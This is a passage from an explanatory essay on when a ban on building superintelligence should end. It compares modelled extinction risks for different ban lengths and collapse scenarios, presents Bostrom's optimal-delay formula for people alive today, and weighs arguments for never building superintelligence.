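Learning might not be gradual either. Suppose ordinary researchers make no progress, but enhanced researchers arrive in year 35 and reduce the risk from 20 to 5 percent. A ban that ended in year 20 would then leave a total risk of 24 percent, which is worse than no ban, while one that lasted until year 35 would lower the total to 12 percent. If MIRI is right that only much more intelligent people can solve alignment, a ban that ends a few years too early could waste nearly all the effort put into it.

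### If the ban collapses at a bad moment

The model also assumes that a careful developer builds superintelligence when the ban ends. Suppose instead that the ban collapses, and that haste and compute overhang make the next developer twice as likely as a careful one to cause a catastrophe.

| Ban ends after | Total risk with a careful builder | Total risk after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16% | 30% |
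| 20 years | 14% | 24% |
| 36 years | 13% | 19% |
| 50 years | 14% | 17% |

If a ban collapsed in roughly its first 30 years, people would be worse off than if a careful developer had gone ahead at the start. If governments planned a 36-year ban with a 2 percent chance of collapse each year, the total risk would average just over 20 percent, slightly worse than with no ban. At 1 percent a year, the average would be about 17 percent and the ban would still help. This also assumes that today's developers are careful. If they are already as reckless as the people who would build after a collapse, a collapse would add far less risk.

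This is a reason to plan, when designing a ban, how it will end. A government that expects to lose power might do better to lift the restrictions gradually and share its safety research than to enforce them until the last day.

### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves future generations aside and asks which choice would give people alive today the longest lives on average. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to build now or never, building would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years averages out to about 40 years.

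When people can also choose to wait, his simplest model gives the best delay as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here p is the initial risk from building, r is the yearly rate at which it falls, and m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, people should build at once.

With the same 20 percent risk halving every 20 years, a delay of 36 years makes humanity's survival most likely, but no delay at all gives living people the longest average life. The initial risk would have to be above about 41 percent for any delay to lengthen their lives on average. So two people could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about a ban, because one cares about humanity as a whole and the other about the people alive now.

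The average is a questionable guide to what people want, since few would accept a 90 percent chance of dying soon for a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom allows for this in later models, where people value extra years less the more they already have, and the best delays become somewhat longer. The old and the sick also have less time to wait than a healthy teenager, who could let researchers work for decades.

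*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has upset some readers. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes it as "AI accelerationism", which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his models don't by themselves support any policy, and a reply in the comments on the forum version presents concern for existing people as only one part of a fuller moral view. The paper leaves out future generations, and concern for them is much of the reason to fear extinction.

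### Never building it

Some people would reject the search for the right date because they think nobody should ever build superintelligence. They would argue that a later generation could lift a ban but could not reverse extinction, and that no company or government has the right to take that risk for everyone else. Even a superintelligence that worked safely and as intended might leave people with no important decisions to make, and someone who values self-government could oppose building it for that reason alone.

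Binder's model suggests that if humanity faces even a small constant risk from other causes, it will eventually die out, so at some point any gamble that could remove the risk is better than waiting. A supporter of never building superintelligence can deny that the other risks are constant, because better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons might reduce them for good. In the model above, if the other risk were zero, the total would keep falling for as long as the ban lasted, so there would never be a best year to end it.

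Another reply, from Barnett, is that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. In 2003, Bostrom used the term "existential risk" to cover both extinction and anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject permanent stagnation. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish, and they deny that people must choose between racing to build AI and staying on one planet until they die out.

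But a world without superintelligence might still have a splendid future if biotechnology could cure ageing and ordinary engineering could take people to other planets. That future would probably arrive later, and it could be much poorer if enforcing the ban meant holding back computing in general. The loss from a permanent ban therefore depends on how much people could achieve without superintelligence, which nobody knows.

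A society could also end up never building superintelligent AI without having decided against it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. If the officials in charge are usually healthy and not very old, each successive group may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks rivalry between countries would probably end the delays, but a single world authority could continue them indefinitely.

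A commenter on Barnett's essay takes a position between these views. He wants governments to permanently ban any powerful system that nobody can rigorously show to be safe, and to allow the others. This would still cause stagnation, though not deliberately, if no such system could be shown to be safe. Safety would also depend on the restrictions themselves, so they would have to outlast every government that wanted to relax them.
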